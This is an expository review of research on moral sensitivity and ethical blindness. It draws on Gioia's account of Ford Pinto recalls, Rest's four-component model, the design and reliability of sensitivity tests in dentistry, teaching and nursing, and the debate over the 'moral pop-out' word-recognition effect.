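# Moral sensitivity, moral awareness and ethical blindness: what research shows about noticing ethical issues

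## What it means to notice an ethical issue

Moral sensitivity is the ability to see that a situation has an ethical side, whom it affects and what one could do about it. Some authors call it ethical sensitivity. Psychologists treat it as one part of moral behavior, alongside working out what is right, wanting to do it and managing to do it. They have measured it since the 1980s, mostly among professionals and students in fields such as dentistry, medicine, accounting and counseling. The research builds on the observation that people sometimes do harm without realizing, at the time, that they faced an ethical decision.

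One of the fullest first-hand accounts of this comes from Dennis Gioia, who joined the Ford Motor Company in the summer of 1972 with an engineering degree, an MBA and a record of demonstrating against the Vietnam War. He told doubtful friends that he could do more to change business from the inside. A year later he was Ford's Field Recall Coordinator, overseeing about 100 active recall campaigns and making the first recommendation on new ones. He later became a professor of management and described the experience in *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (1992), reprinted in a collection of business-ethics classics (Gioia, 2013).

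The Pinto was a small, cheap car with its fuel tank between the rear bumper and the rear axle. In Ford's own crash tests, the tank often ruptured when something struck the car from behind at 31 miles per hour. Gioia and his colleagues did not at first know about those tests. They had only a few field reports of Pintos "lighting up" after slow rear-end collisions. One report included photographs of a burned-out car in which several people had died. Gioia remembers feeling uneasy about it and filing it without flagging it. Some time later, he saw an incinerated Pinto at the depot where Ford inspected failed vehicles. He was immediately revolted and brought the case to his department for review. His colleagues wondered why he had bothered, and everyone, including Gioia, voted against recommending a recall. When the office later learned of the crash-test data, it compared the Pinto with rival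 small cars, found it "merely the worst of a bad lot", and again voted against a recall, with Gioia in the majority. He left Ford in 1975. Three years later, the federal safety regulator declared the car defective, and Ford recalled the 1971–1976 models.

Early in the job, Gioia sometimes woke at night wondering whether he had left some unknown person at risk. He writes that this soon faded, and considering people's lives became "a fairly removed, dispassionate process". He thought the job required this detachment, because strong feeling could paralyze someone with so many files to review. The office vocabulary also encouraged detachment. Ford's lawyers forbade the word "problem", even in service bulletins, and prescribed "condition" instead. Gioia writes of the recall decision, "I remember no strong *ethical* overtones to the case whatsoever."

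Gioia says nobody at his desk weighed lives against money, although in the public version of the Pinto story Ford knowingly put a price on lives and chose the money. He explains his conduct by what psychologists call a script, a stored pattern that people use to recognize a kind of situation and act in it. His script for recalls had two cues, a high number of reports or a directly traceable cause. When a file showed neither, he let it pass without active thought, and the script did not include considering whether that was right. Gioia also lists less flattering explanations (his old values had been bluster, he feared losing a good job, the company had co-opted him) and concedes that his own may look somewhat self-serving.

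### Four ways to arrive at the same act

Gioia complained that most models of ethical decision making assume people recognize a dilemma when they face one. Most researchers of moral sensitivity start from a model that does not assume this. James Rest, an American psychologist, set it out in the 1980s and divided moral action into sensitivity, judgment, motivation and character. As Jordan (2007) summarizes the model in *Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action*, sensitivity is awareness of how one's actions affect others and of the different ways one could respond. Judgment is deciding which response is morally right, motivation is putting that response ahead of competing wants, and character is carrying it out when this turns out to be hard.

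Suppose a woman sells her old bicycle to a neighbor's teenage son and does not tell him that the front brake slips in the rain. She could have stayed silent for several reasons, and someone watching the sale would see no difference between them. She may be so used to the fault that it never occurs to her that the boy would want to know, which is a failure of sensitivity. She may think of telling him but conclude that buyers should inspect what they buy and that she owes him no list of defects. In that case she has noticed the issue and, most people would say, judged it badly. She may believe she ought to tell him but want the full price more, which is a failure of motivation. Or she may fully intend to tell him but never find the moment, because the boy is so happy and his father is already counting out the money. Rest classed that kind of failure under character.

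The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one failure does little for another. A lecture on what sellers owe buyers would help the woman who judged badly but not the one who lost her nerve. Muriel Bebeau, who worked with Rest, applied this reasoning to 41 dental practitioners whom a licensing board had disciplined and sent for ethics instruction. In *Promoting Ethical Development and Professionalism* (2008), she reports that 38 of them fell short on at least one of the four components, as measured by five tests. Their shortcomings did not always match what the offense suggested. Some dentists had defrauded insurers or Medicaid to get a patient needed care. They looked greedy, but their test results and their ideas of a dentist's role suggested an unbounded sense of duty. Eight others, who had provided specialist treatment below a specialist's standard, all scored acceptably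 on sensitivity and low on judgment. The figure of 38 in 41 is weaker evidence than it looks, because many dentists with clean records might also fall short on at least one of five tests. The eight cases are better evidence because one kind of offense went with one pattern of scores.

Gioia's own conduct is harder to classify than Jordan's review suggests. In the version that opens her review, the coordinator looks over the evidence, including photographs, and votes against a recall, which makes the case a clear example of not noticing. In the longer account, he files the photographs, is later shaken by the wreck, raises the matter and only then votes no. Filing the photographs may have been a lapse of sensitivity. But by the first vote he had noticed something. He then checked the case against the office's criteria and found that it did not meet them, which is closer to a failure of judgment.

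### Why judgment was not enough

Before Rest, moral psychologists mostly studied judgment. Lawrence Kohlberg, whose 1969 stage theory set the agenda, held that people develop morally by reasoning about right and wrong in increasingly mature ways. He and his followers studied that reasoning by giving people dilemmas to resolve, so the researcher had already identified the ethical issue for them. Kohlberg also counted an action as moral only if it followed a judgment of right or wrong. Huff and Furchert (2020) point out that, on this view, the Good Samaritan of the parable did not act morally, because he stopped for a wounded stranger out of compassion, without first making such a judgment.

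Researchers kept focusing on moral judgment partly because they had good instruments for measuring it early on. One was Rest's Defining Issues Test of 1979, a questionnaire that yields a score and that researchers have since used in thousands of studies. In NASPA's *Why Use the Four Component Model to Examine Moral Character Development*, a conversation about research on American college students, one contributor gives the test's availability as a main reason for the dominance of judgment. Yet when the students described their important experiences, moral sensitivity came up more often than any other component of the model, especially early in college.

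Judgment scores, however, predicted behavior only modestly. Citing a 1980 review by Augusto Blasi and a later one by Rest and two colleagues, Jordan reports that judgment explains about 10–15% of the variance in moral behavior. That is a correlation of roughly .32 to .39, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. More recently, Wu and Liu (2014), in *Association between Moral Reasoning and Moral Behavior*, pooled 50 studies with 16,738 participants and found weaker links. Moral reasoning had a correlation of .238 with ethical behavior and −.188 with unethical behavior, which is about 6% and 4% of the variance. Wu and Liu take the result as a vindication of reasoning, since both correlations are reliably different from zero, and the link with ethical behavior was stronger in studies that used a standardized test. Reasoning does matter, but a person's score on a test of it is a weak guide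 to what that person will do on a given day.

The weak link between judgment and behavior shows that a theory of moral action needs more than judgment. Some of the writing on moral sensitivity comes close to assigning the unexplained 90% or so of the variance to the other three components, but that variance also includes measurement error, luck, and everything about the situation that no trait of the person captures. Finding out whether sensitivity explains a large part of it would require measuring sensitivity and behavior in the same people.

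### A logical order, with loops

Rest and his colleagues warned against treating the four components (noticing, judging, choosing and acting) as a fixed sequence. In a 1999 passage that Jordan quotes, they wrote that sensitivity logically comes before judgment, but that the components follow no "set temporal order" and have "complex feed-forward and feed-backward loops" between them. Bebeau likewise says that a person may enter the process at any of the four. For example, someone might act on an intuition, think about it afterwards, and only then see whom the act affected.

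In the bicycle sale, the seller may not think about the brake because she wants the full price, so her motivation shapes what she notices. A settled judgment can have the same effect. If she decided years ago that buyers look after themselves, she may no longer consider a sale from the buyer's side. In Gioia's account, too, he learned what the job rewarded, learned to suppress his feelings in order to do it, and then noticed less in the files. If this is right, the seller may truly not have noticed the brake, and what she wanted may explain why.

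Rest's model is popular, but there is limited data on how closely its components are related. Bebeau describes a dissertation by Di You, who sampled 120 dental students and found correlations between .004 and .26 among tests of the four components. Bebeau reads these as support for Rest's claim that the capacities are distinct, but unreliable tests also correlate weakly, whatever they measure. Results were mixed in an earlier study that Jordan reviews, where sensitivity and judgment correlated at .51 among first-year dental students but at a non-significant .24 among third-year students. When Jordan wrote in 2007, nobody had yet shown that people move through the components in sequence.

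### What counts as noticing

Researchers have defined moral sensitivity in different ways, which Jordan sorts into three groups. Rest's definition combines recognizing moral issues with feeling. He held that no moral thought is wholly without emotion, and later versions of his definition include empathy, reading other people's reactions and seeing things from their point of view. A narrower definition includes only the ability to recognize the moral issues in a situation. The third group of definitions requires a person both to recognize a moral issue and to consider it important, so someone who notices an issue but gives it no weight does not count as sensitive.

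Whether Gioia counts as morally sensitive depends on the definition. He writes that he knew he could, "on moral grounds", have put most of the vehicles he was tracking up for recall, at the risk of being known as a "bleeding heart". Under the narrow definition, this is strong evidence that he was not blind, at least about his work in general, because he could pick out the moral consideration. If sensitivity requires feeling, he had it when he lay awake and lost it within months, apart from one afternoon at the depot. If it requires seeing the issue as important, he lacked it for the Pinto, which was a minor problem by his office's standards. Two studies of "moral sensitivity" can therefore classify the same person differently.

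Three further terms have distinct meanings. Moral sensitivity is an ability, which a person has even when not using it. Moral awareness is the recognition, on a particular occasion, that a situation raises an ethical issue. Someone with little sensitivity can become aware of an issue because a colleague points out that someone could get hurt, while a sensitive person can sometimes miss one. Moral attentiveness is a lasting tendency to notice and think about the ethical side of experience, and has its own research literature. Researchers often use the first two terms interchangeably. Jordan's review of sensitivity tests, for example, includes one that Butterfield, Treviño and Weaver describe as measuring moral awareness. They define it as recognizing that a decision could affect someone's interests, welfare or expectations in a way that may conflict with ethical standards.

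### Who decides that something was missed

Saying that someone failed to notice an ethical issue assumes that the issue was there, and someone else has to judge that it was. Test makers have drawn their lists of issues from professional codes, panels of experts and, in one Finnish study of how students handled a foster-care case, what the participants wrote. Each choice implies a view of what ethics covers. Jordan notes that Butterfield and his colleagues counted legal issues as moral ones without explaining why. A respondent who doesn't list an issue may have missed it or may have thought it too trivial to write down, but gets the same score either way.

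The standard is no firmer outside the laboratory. The Pinto did not meet the recall office's shared criteria, and Gioia seemed odd there for bringing it up. He used the case for years in his MBA classes, where some students found his votes understandable for the time and others called him a charlatan. For several years after he first taught the case, Gioia remained convinced that he had decided correctly. He later changed his mind, although the facts of 1973 were the same.

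The other difficulty is that a person who had seen the ethical issue would also say "I did not see it", since that is the kinder explanation for both speaker and listeners. The speaker may be lying, or may have come to believe it after years of retelling. Someone who justified the act to himself at the time, so that his moral standards did not seem to apply (psychologists call this moral disengagement), may sincerely remember no conflict. Gioia allows that his own reflections may be "personal revisionist history", but he offers one fact that does not depend on his memory of what he felt. He owned a Pinto throughout his time on the case and later sold it to his sister. This is good evidence that he did not believe the car was unusually dangerous. It is weaker evidence about whether he saw an ethical question in the file, because a man can be wrong about how likely a car is to burn and still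 know that people's lives depend on his judgment.

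## How moral sensitivity is measured

Asking people "Is there an ethical issue here?" cannot show whether they would notice one on their own, because the question draws their attention to it. For example, a woman selling a bicycle with a faulty brake will think about the brake if she is asked whether she ought to mention it, even if it would not otherwise have crossed her mind. This is called cueing, which means revealing through the wording of a question or case that ethics is at issue. Anyone who designs a test of moral sensitivity has to deal with it.

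In the 1990s, Darcia Narvaez, a psychologist who wrote with Rest, distinguished moral perception from moral interpretation. Perception is realizing that a moral situation is present, and interpretation is working out what it involves. As Jordan points out, people who know that a test is about ethics skip the first step. Their answers can still show how thoroughly they examine a case.

The tests in Jordan's review differ widely in how strongly they hint that ethics is the subject. One team gave medical students a case and told them to list all the ethical issues in it. Scott Reynolds told business executives that they were helping an "Ethics Resource Committee" and had them rate statements such as "There are very important ethical aspects to this situation", which made those aspects hard to overlook. Henriikka Clarkeburn gave science students much less of a hint. She showed them a proposal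 for genetically modifying animals in medical research and asked for three issues or questions that people should discuss before deciding on it. Similarly, Butterfield and his colleagues told respondents only that the study concerned decisions in competitive settings.

Hiding the purpose can make scores misleadingly low. A student who sees several moral problems in the animal proposal, but thinks the exercise is about science, may write down three technical questions and score zero. Jordan thinks it is reasonable to reveal the purpose when the aim is to check whether professionals know their own code of ethics. She leans toward concealing it in fields that have no such code or where moral issues come up only occasionally. Researchers who test language models face the same choice, because they can mention ethics in the prompt or leave it out.

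### The Dental Ethical Sensitivity Test

Bebeau and Rest published the Dental Ethical Sensitivity Test in 1982, and it became the model for several later tests. In each of its four cases, a dental student follows a recorded encounter between a dentist and a patient, then takes the dentist's role and responds. The student then answers questions about what they would recommend, what concerns the patient has, and why their plan is the right one. Raters check the answers against a list of issues that experts identified in the case. They might check whether the student considered if the patient is competent to decide, if he understands the state of his health, and if the recommended treatment makes sense given what he can afford.

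The students know that the test is about professional ethics, so a high score shows that they can find the issues when they are looking for them, but not whether they would look when busy with patients.

The test performs fairly well as a measure. Jordan reports a correlation of .87 between raters on the issues that the experts had picked out. When students retook the test about two weeks later, their two sets of scores correlated at .69. Internal consistency, the extent to which people who do well on one part of a test also do well on the rest, usually ranges from 0 to 1. It was .61 for first-year students, which is somewhat low, and .78 for juniors, who are in their third year. Juniors also noticed more than first-years. They know more dentistry, but dental faculty could distinguish a student's ethical sensitivity from technical and social competence.

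### Counting the issues people name

Mary Brabeck and her colleagues adapted the dental questions for schools in the Racial Ethical Sensitivity Test of 2000. The test has five videotaped scenes, each containing five to nine issues of racial intolerance that the researchers had identified beforehand. They told respondents that it assessed sensitivity to issues that arise in schools, a milder cue than the word "ethics". Scores two weeks apart correlated at .65. Scores were not significantly related to a questionnaire on multicultural awareness and skills, but scores on a later computer version correlated at .59 with a measure of attitudes toward racial and gender equality. This correlation could arise because people who care about equality notice more in the scenes, or because they are readier to call what everyone noticed an ethical issue.

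Rebecca Ann Lind and two colleagues went furthest in hiding their purpose. In a 1998 study, they showed 111 people a television news story about a hit-and-run accident, then interviewed them, supposedly about their opinions of TV news. The interviewers avoided any hint of ethics, and coders later counted the points each viewer had raised about how the station reported the story. On average, viewers named 3.63 of 11 ethical issues, 1.93 of 11 consequences of those issues, and 1.74 of the 6 groups of people those consequences affected. They did better on the story's general features, mentioning about 5 of 10.

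The score of 3.63 is out of 11 issues that researchers found by studying one news item closely. A viewer who raises three or four of them in conversation has plainly noticed that the story had an ethical side, so the score does not necessarily mean that people miss most of the ethics in front of them.

A newer test for teachers can show where such low totals come from. Maxwell, Boon and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptation and Validation of a Test of Ethical Sensitivity in Teaching*, followed the dental model and tested 354 educators, nearly all of them in Canada, Australia and the United States. Each watched two short animated films. In one, a mother has told her son's teacher about a dangerous situation at home, and the teacher has promised to keep it confidential. Each film had nine features to recognize, and a rater gave one point for each feature if the written answers showed any reasonable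 evidence that the respondent had recognized it. The mean score was 6.49 out of 18.

The points were very unevenly spread, however. Of the 354 educators, 333 recognized that the teachers should bring the child's situation to the attention of the school or of child protection. Only 44 recognized that staff need sufficient evidence before they report suspected abuse. Nearly everyone saw the main issue, so the average was low because respondents missed the features around it. Maxwell and colleagues suspect that many respondents thought their task was to name the most important misconduct in each film. They recommend rewording the questions to make the task clearer. This would probably raise the scores, but it would also add cues to questions that already mention values, obligations and rights.

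The test also ranked people unreliably. Its person reliability, a figure comparable to internal consistency, was between .23 and .29. The highest correlation one can expect between a test and any other measure is roughly the square root of the test's reliability, which here is about .5, even if the other measure is perfect. It is therefore hard to interpret the finding that scores did not differ significantly between career stages, or that 18 "exemplary" educators, whom the researchers had sought among winners of teaching awards, averaged only 7.33. These figures do not support using the test to compare one teacher with another, although Maxwell and colleagues call it valid and reliable.

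### Asking people about themselves

Scoring open answers takes time, and most instruments for nurses are self-rating questionnaires. The most common is the Moral Sensitivity Questionnaire, which the Swedish nursing researcher Kim Lützén and her colleagues developed in the 1990s. In the original, nurses rate their agreement with 30 statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The statements fall into six groups, including benevolence, the experience of moral conflict and reliance on physicians' knowledge. A shorter version from 2006 has nine statements.

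People cannot report what they fail to notice, which is a problem for self-report questionnaires. Suppose two nurses each meet 50 situations in which a patient's privacy is at risk. The first notices 10 of them and acts well every time. The second notices 45, acts well in 40, and lets 5 pass because she is busy. If both fill in a questionnaire about how reliably they protect patients' privacy, the first can recall no lapses and the second can recall five, so the first will honestly give herself the higher rating.

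Many items on such scales are not about noticing ethical issues. In *Development and validation of nursing students' moral sensitivity questionnaire in Taiwan*, Lee and Huang (2024) had students rate statements such as "I provide quality care to all patients regardless of their identities". Another item is about confidence in carrying out aseptic procedures. A student who agrees with both has described a conscientious nurse, who may or may not be herself, but researchers learn little from her answers about what she notices on a ward.

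Self-ratings also reflect the wish to look good. Bishop (2015), in *Moral Sensitivity*, gave American nursing students a version of Lützén's questionnaire and a scale of social desirability, the tendency to present oneself favorably. Students who scored higher on that scale rated themselves as more morally sensitive. In the test by Butterfield and his colleagues, respondents listed issues without knowing that ethics was the subject, and Jordan reports no such link for that test.

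Reviewers have recently graded the nursing scales by COSMIN, a set of standards for judging questionnaires in health research. An A means that researchers can recommend a scale, a B that it needs more validation, and a C that they should not use it. Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *The psychometric properties of instruments measuring ethical sensitivity in nursing*, examined 29 studies and gave an A to only two instruments, one for nursing students and one for nurses in intensive care. Lützén's original questionnaire got a B. The internal consistency of its subscales ranged from .08 to .82 across studies, and a value of .08 means that the statements in a subscale have almost nothing in common. Researchers who translated or revised the questionnaire have sorted its items into two to eight groups. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Instrument choice for assessing ethical sensitivity in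 nursing students*, similarly gave an A to only one of 13 instruments, a B to eight and a C to four.

To earn an A, a scale needs evidence that its content is suitable and at least weak evidence that answers to its items are consistent with one another. A scale can therefore earn an A even if no one has checked whether high scorers notice more ethical issues than low scorers. Zhou and colleagues also found no study that had tested whether scores change when people's sensitivity changes, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use the scores to evaluate an ethics course.

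An obvious way to check a questionnaire is to compare it with a test based on cases. Zhou and colleagues describe one such comparison, which used a test by L. M. Byrd with ten scenarios from everyday nursing. Its scores had no significant correlation with those on Lützén's questionnaire. This is weak evidence against the questionnaire, because Byrd's test, which Zhou and colleagues graded C, was itself unreliable. When nurses took it twice, their two sets of scores correlated at only .17, so it was unlikely to correlate with any other measure.

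Averages from different countries are even harder to interpret. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The level of moral sensitivity among nurses*, pooled 99 studies with 29,387 nurses and found a mean of 4.49, which they call moderate. Chinese nurses averaged 5.22 and Turkish nurses 3.28. But Zhao and colleagues also found that the result depended on which questionnaire a study used. In at least one Turkish version, 1 stands for full agreement and 7 for none, the reverse of the original. If those scores were averaged without correction, the low Turkish figure could partly reflect the reversed numbering. Culture also complicates the comparison. Lee and Huang note that Japanese nurses mostly decide as a team and score lower on autonomy, which need not mean that they notice fewer ethical issues.

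Self-ratings can fall as people learn. In *Moral sensitivity of nursing students*, Roldán-Merino, Jiménez-Herrera and colleagues surveyed 611 students in Spain with a questionnaire on which a lower score means more sensitivity. Fourth-year students scored as less sensitive than second-years on one of its two subscales (means of 25.8 and 22.9), though their total scores did not differ significantly. The researchers attribute this difference to the ethics teaching that students receive early on. Another possibility is that students near the end of their training have had more occasions to see themselves fall short.

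### One case, scored in two ways

An invented case shows how the two methods can disagree. An 81-year-old man who is hard of hearing is due to have a procedure this morning. He asks the nurse what the form in front of him is for. His daughter whispers, "Don't frighten him, just get him to sign." A visitor is sitting by the next bed, and the nurse has three more patients to prepare. Two nursing students, Nora and Tom, write down what they would do and why.

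Nora writes: "I would tell him exactly what the procedure is. He asked an honest question, and patients always deserve the truth."

Tom writes: "I'd wait until the visitor has gone and make sure his hearing aid is in, because I don't think he knows what he is signing. The daughter is scared, so I'd talk to her too, but it's up to him. I might leave out the worst of the risks."

A rater now gives one point for each of five listed issues that an answer shows some sign of recognizing. Nora and Tom also rate themselves from 1 to 7 on an item from Lee and Huang's questionnaire about answering patients' questions: "it is important to me to be truthful and honest". Nora circles 7 without hesitation. Tom remembers a few times he softened bad news and circles 5.

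| | Nora | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| The patient is entitled to the truth about the procedure | 1 | 0 |
| He may not understand what he is signing | 0 | 1 |
| The decision is his and not his daughter's | 0 | 1 |
| The daughter is afraid and needs attention | 0 | 1 |
| The visitor can overhear private matters | 0 | 1 |
| **Issues recognized (out of 5)** | **1** | **4** |
| **Self-rating (1 to 7)** | **7** | **5** |

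Tom scores higher than Nora on the issue list but lower on the self-rating. The list is probably the better measure of noticing because it depends on what each of them picked out of the case. However, longer answers tend to earn more points on it, and Tom wrote more. He also proposes to withhold some of the risks, which many people would consider worse than anything Nora overlooked. If he knows that the man is entitled to hear them, that is a failure of judgment, and a test of sensitivity should not lower his score for it. The rater has only three sentences to go on and cannot tell whether he knows.

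### What the scores predict

Bebeau, Rest and a colleague compared scores on the dental test with scores on the Defining Issues Test, the usual measure of moral judgment. People who take the Defining Issues Test read several moral dilemmas, say what the main character should do, and then rate and rank a list of considerations by their importance to that decision. They score higher the more weight they give to moral principles over self-interest or convention. Because the considerations are already on the page, a person who would not have thought of them can still score well.

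The correlations, .51 among first-years and a non-significant .24 among juniors, suggest that the two tests overlap without measuring the same thing. They are too uncertain to show that sensitivity and judgment become less closely related during training. Jordan lists 130 students in the older group, but a correlation of .24 would be statistically significant in a sample that large, so the figure must come from a smaller number of them. The gap between .51 and .24 may be due to chance.

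Moral sensitivity scores have mostly weak links with other traits. Auditors who thought that moral standards depend on circumstances noticed slightly fewer issues (a correlation of −.16). A 1998 study of marketing researchers found no significant link with empathy, although Rest's definition suggests there should be one. According to Jordan, one of the weakest parts of this research is the testing of whether scores correlate with what they should.

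There is even less evidence linking moral sensitivity to behavior. When Jordan looked for a link in 2007, she could cite only an experiment in which people who saw a pollution dilemma as an ethical decision were more likely to cooperate than those who saw it as, for instance, a business decision. That experiment examined how people classify a choice and did not use a sensitivity test. In Taiwan, Lee and Huang found a correlation of .523 between students' self-rated moral sensitivity and their performance as interns. This is weak evidence that noticing ethical issues is linked to performance, because the questionnaire includes statements about keeping proper records, following standard procedures and working under sterile conditions. Good interns have reason to agree with those statements whatever they notice, and are presumably graded on the same habits. When 40 students filled in the questionnaire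 again after three months, their scores correlated with the earlier ones at only .447.

Nearly all tests of moral sensitivity cover a single field, so they cannot directly show whether it is one general ability or a separate skill in each profession. Some results suggest that people learn to see the ethical issues in their own field. Juniors outscored first-years in dentistry, and practitioners outscored students in marketing research. Other results suggest that knowing a field is different from noticing its ethical issues. Biology students found no more moral issues in cases about gene therapy and cloning than psychology students did. Medical students named more technical issues with each year of training, but the number of ethical issues they named peaked in the second year and then fell.

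If noticing ethical issues does not simply follow from expertise, it might be a general ability, but people's performance also seems to vary between cases within one profession. Medical students found it easier to identify ethical issues in a case about a man with HIV than in cases about infertility counseling or delirium. First-year dental students who did well on one part of the dental test did not reliably do well on the others. To test whether the ability is general, researchers would need to give the same people cases from several areas of life and check whether the same people do best each time. Such a study could show, for example, whether a dentist who quickly sees that a patient cannot afford a crown is also quick to think of the brake when selling a bicycle. None of the studies in Jordan's review made that comparison.

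## Whether moral content is detected automatically

Tests of moral sensitivity give people time to study a case and write down what they find. Some psychologists have looked for a faster kind of noticing, in which moral content catches a person's attention within a fraction of a second, before the person has decided to look for it. If people have this ability, ethical issues should be harder to miss, and anyone explaining why people still miss them would have to say why the ability did not help.

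The best-known evidence comes from *The moral pop-out effect*, in which Gantman and Van Bavel (2014) flashed single words on a screen so briefly that viewers missed many of them. Viewers recognized moral words more often than other words, which the two psychologists called the moral pop-out effect.

### Words at the edge of visibility

In a later version of the task, the viewer sits alone in a dim room, about 16 inches from a monitor. A small cross appears for 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds, varied at random so that the viewer does not settle into a rhythm. White letters replace it for about 40 milliseconds, followed by a row of ampersands in the same spot, which makes the letters harder to read. The viewer presses one key if the letters formed a word and another if they did not. About half of the strings are invented, like "kroaf" in the practice round. The instructions describe the study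 as being about current events and language skills.

The moral words include "kill", "should" and "just". The researchers matched them as closely as they could in length, frequency and meaning with non-moral words such as "die", "could" and "even". A separate group of students rated the words' moral relevance on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the moral words an average of 3.84 and the others 2.03. Raters also found the moral words more extreme and more emotionally arousing, and emotional words are easier to recognize whether or not they are moral. But when the researchers pooled three experiments and adjusted for these differences, the moral words were still easier to recognize.

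People recognize moral words more often than other words only when the words are barely visible. In one experiment, researchers showed words for 20 to 100 milliseconds. Viewers correctly classified 36% of words at the shortest durations, 71% at 40 to 60 milliseconds, and 90% at the longest. In the middle range, they correctly classified 75% of the moral words and 67% of the others. The difference was not significant at shorter or longer durations.

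The 36% is lower than the 50% expected from random guessing because viewers who saw nothing tended to answer "nonword". Answers therefore depend partly on how people guess, and a half-seen moral word might make someone readier to answer "word" without being any easier to see. Researchers usually check for this by counting how often people wrongly answer "word" to an invented string. Here, the researchers could not do that separately for moral and non-moral words, because the invented strings do not come in moral and non-moral versions.

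### Wanted murderers and a newspaper story

Hungry people recognize briefly flashed food words better than others do. Gantman and Van Bavel thought that moral words might stand out for a similar reason, because people care about justice and about belonging to a group. If so, moral words should stand out less when people feel that justice has been done. They tested this in two experiments with students at New York University, reported in *Exposure to Justice Diminishes Moral Perception* (2016).

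In the first, 79 students spent a minute looking at a crime-prevention poster with the faces of 11 men wanted for murder. The word "arrested" ran across two of the faces for some students and across eight for others. Everyone then did the word task, with each string on screen for 40 milliseconds. Overall, they recognized 63% of the moral words and 58% of the non-moral ones.

In the second experiment, 85 students read an invented *New York Times* article about a homeless man who saves a woman from a mugger. The mugger stabs him to death, and people walk past the body for hours. The two versions of the article differed only in the last line, where the police either had or had not caught the killer. The table's percentages for this experiment cover words shown for 40 to 60 milliseconds.

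| What the students saw | Moral words recognized | Non-moral words recognized | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster, 2 of 11 men arrested | 61% | 53% | 8 |
| Poster, 8 of 11 men arrested | 65% | 62% | 3 |
| Article, killer still free | 79% | 69% | 10 |
| Article, killer caught | 71% | 66% | 5 |

As the researchers predicted, the moral words had a smaller advantage in both experiments when justice had been done. But only the article experiment fits the title of their paper. In the poster experiment, students who saw more arrests recognized slightly more moral words than the other group. The advantage shrank because they also recognized far more non-moral words, which a satisfied need for justice does not obviously explain.

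The statistical evidence for the influence of justice is also thin. In the poster experiment, its test statistic was 1.94, just short of the 1.96 required at the usual 5% threshold. The researchers had planned to test students until the end of the semester. They then analyzed the first 39, decided that the sample was too small, and added 40 more. Testing the data halfway and again at the end, and accepting a significant result either time, raises the chance of finding an effect that does not exist from 5% to about 8%. In the article experiment, the corresponding result had a p-value of .053. The evidence for the basic advantage of moral words is stronger. Its test statistic in the poster experiment was 4.72, too large to be explained by the addition of students.

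### Slippers, passengers and nurses

Other psychologists have also obtained the basic effect but explain it differently. Firestone and Scholl (2015), in *Cognition does not affect perception*, argue that what people think, want or value never directly changes what they see. Recognizing a word requires seeing it and matching it to something in memory. An advantage in recognition could come from either step, and they think this one comes from memory.

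Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people recognize "nurse" faster after "doctor" than after "butter", because reading a word makes related words easier to retrieve. This effect is called priming. The moral list included "illegal", "law", "justice", "crime", "guilty" and "jail", which are more closely related to one another than the words in the comparison list, which included "limited", "exchange", "steel", "tired" and "house". Each moral word could therefore have made the next one easier to recognize.

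If that is the explanation, any set of related words should show the same advantage. Firestone and Scholl repeated the experiment with clothing words such as "robe" and "slippers", and with transport words such as "car" and "passenger". Both sets had an advantage over unrelated words, although few people would think that the mind treats clothing or transport as special.

Gantman and Van Bavel accept that memory for meaning plays some part, since nobody could recognize "kill" without it, but they doubt that it explains the whole effect. In a published reply, they argued that moral words have too little meaning in common to prime one another. "Kill" is a violent act and "just" is an abstract quality, whereas "pilot" and "airport" are clearly related. They also pointed out that no one had randomly assigned participants to the moral, clothing or transport words, and that similar results can have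 different causes.

The argument about meaning holds for "kill" and "just" but not for "crime", "guilty" and "jail". The point about causes is fair, because the results with clothing words show only that relatedness is enough to produce such an advantage, and moral words could still have a further advantage of their own. Testing this requires comparing moral words with other words that are equally related to one another, which neither side's main experiments did.

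The justice experiments offer some evidence against simple priming. The word "arrested" appeared more often on the poster with eight arrests, so if the poster merely primed words about crime, that version should have produced the larger advantage, but it produced the smaller one. However, an unsolved murder may stay on people's minds longer than a solved one and keep related words ready in memory. Firestone and Scholl give a similar explanation for the result with hungry people and food words. Researchers who favor a perceptual explanation concede that their method cannot fully separate seeing from readiness in memory, but argue that readiness should help at every display duration. This argument is not convincing, because viewers who see almost nothing, or who already get 90% right, have little room to improve for any reason.

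A moral word shown on the first trial cannot have been primed by an earlier one. Gantman and Van Bavel report that students who saw the poster with two arrests showed the moral advantage on the first trial. They call the analysis exploratory, and it is weaker evidence than it sounds. They fitted a statistical model to the whole dataset, with trials numbered from zero, so the first-trial result is an estimate based largely on later trials. If priming built up over the first few words and then leveled off, such a model could easily miss it.

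A cleaner test would show each person only one word. If the true rates are 75% for moral words and 67% for others, this would take about 500 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A test with fewer people could mix moral words into a long list so that related words rarely follow one another, with clothing words spaced the same way. If priming fully explains both advantages, they should largely disappear. If only the moral advantage remained, moral words would have some property that clothing words lack.

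Such a result would still leave open whether the advantage comes from perception or memory. Firestone and Scholl describe an experiment on symbols that suggests a way to find out. People found a squiggle among its mirror images faster if they had learned to think of it as a "2". The benefit disappeared when a picture of the target stayed on screen, so that no one had to remember it. Researchers could similarly keep a word on screen and ask participants whether the flashed string matched it.

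For the study of ethical blindness, whether moral words are special matters more than whether the advantage in recognizing them comes from perception or memory. If priming explains the advantage, people recognize moral words more easily because they have just read others, and they have no constant alertness to morality. The effect would then be a small-scale version of cueing.

### When the brain responds

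Button presses show only the end of the process. To see what happens earlier, researchers place electrodes on the scalp and average the electrical activity that follows many similar words or pictures. This shows, to within a few milliseconds, when the responses to two kinds of material begin to differ, but much less about why.

In 2020 the researchers who reported the pop-out effect, with three colleagues, recorded brain activity during a version of the word task. Viewers again identified moral words more often. Brain responses differed between words and nonwords about 200 milliseconds after the letters appeared, and between moral and non-moral words about 100 milliseconds later. Differences in how arousing the words were did not explain the result. The order suggests that moral content makes a difference only after the brain has started to treat the letters as a word. That counts against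 the idea that people see moral words more sharply from the start, but it fits both a special sensitivity to morality and priming. A recording with clothing words could help separate these two explanations, because priming alone should produce a similar difference at a similar time.

Not every study finds the same timing. *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots*, a feasibility study, reports a larger response to morally charged words at about 200 milliseconds.

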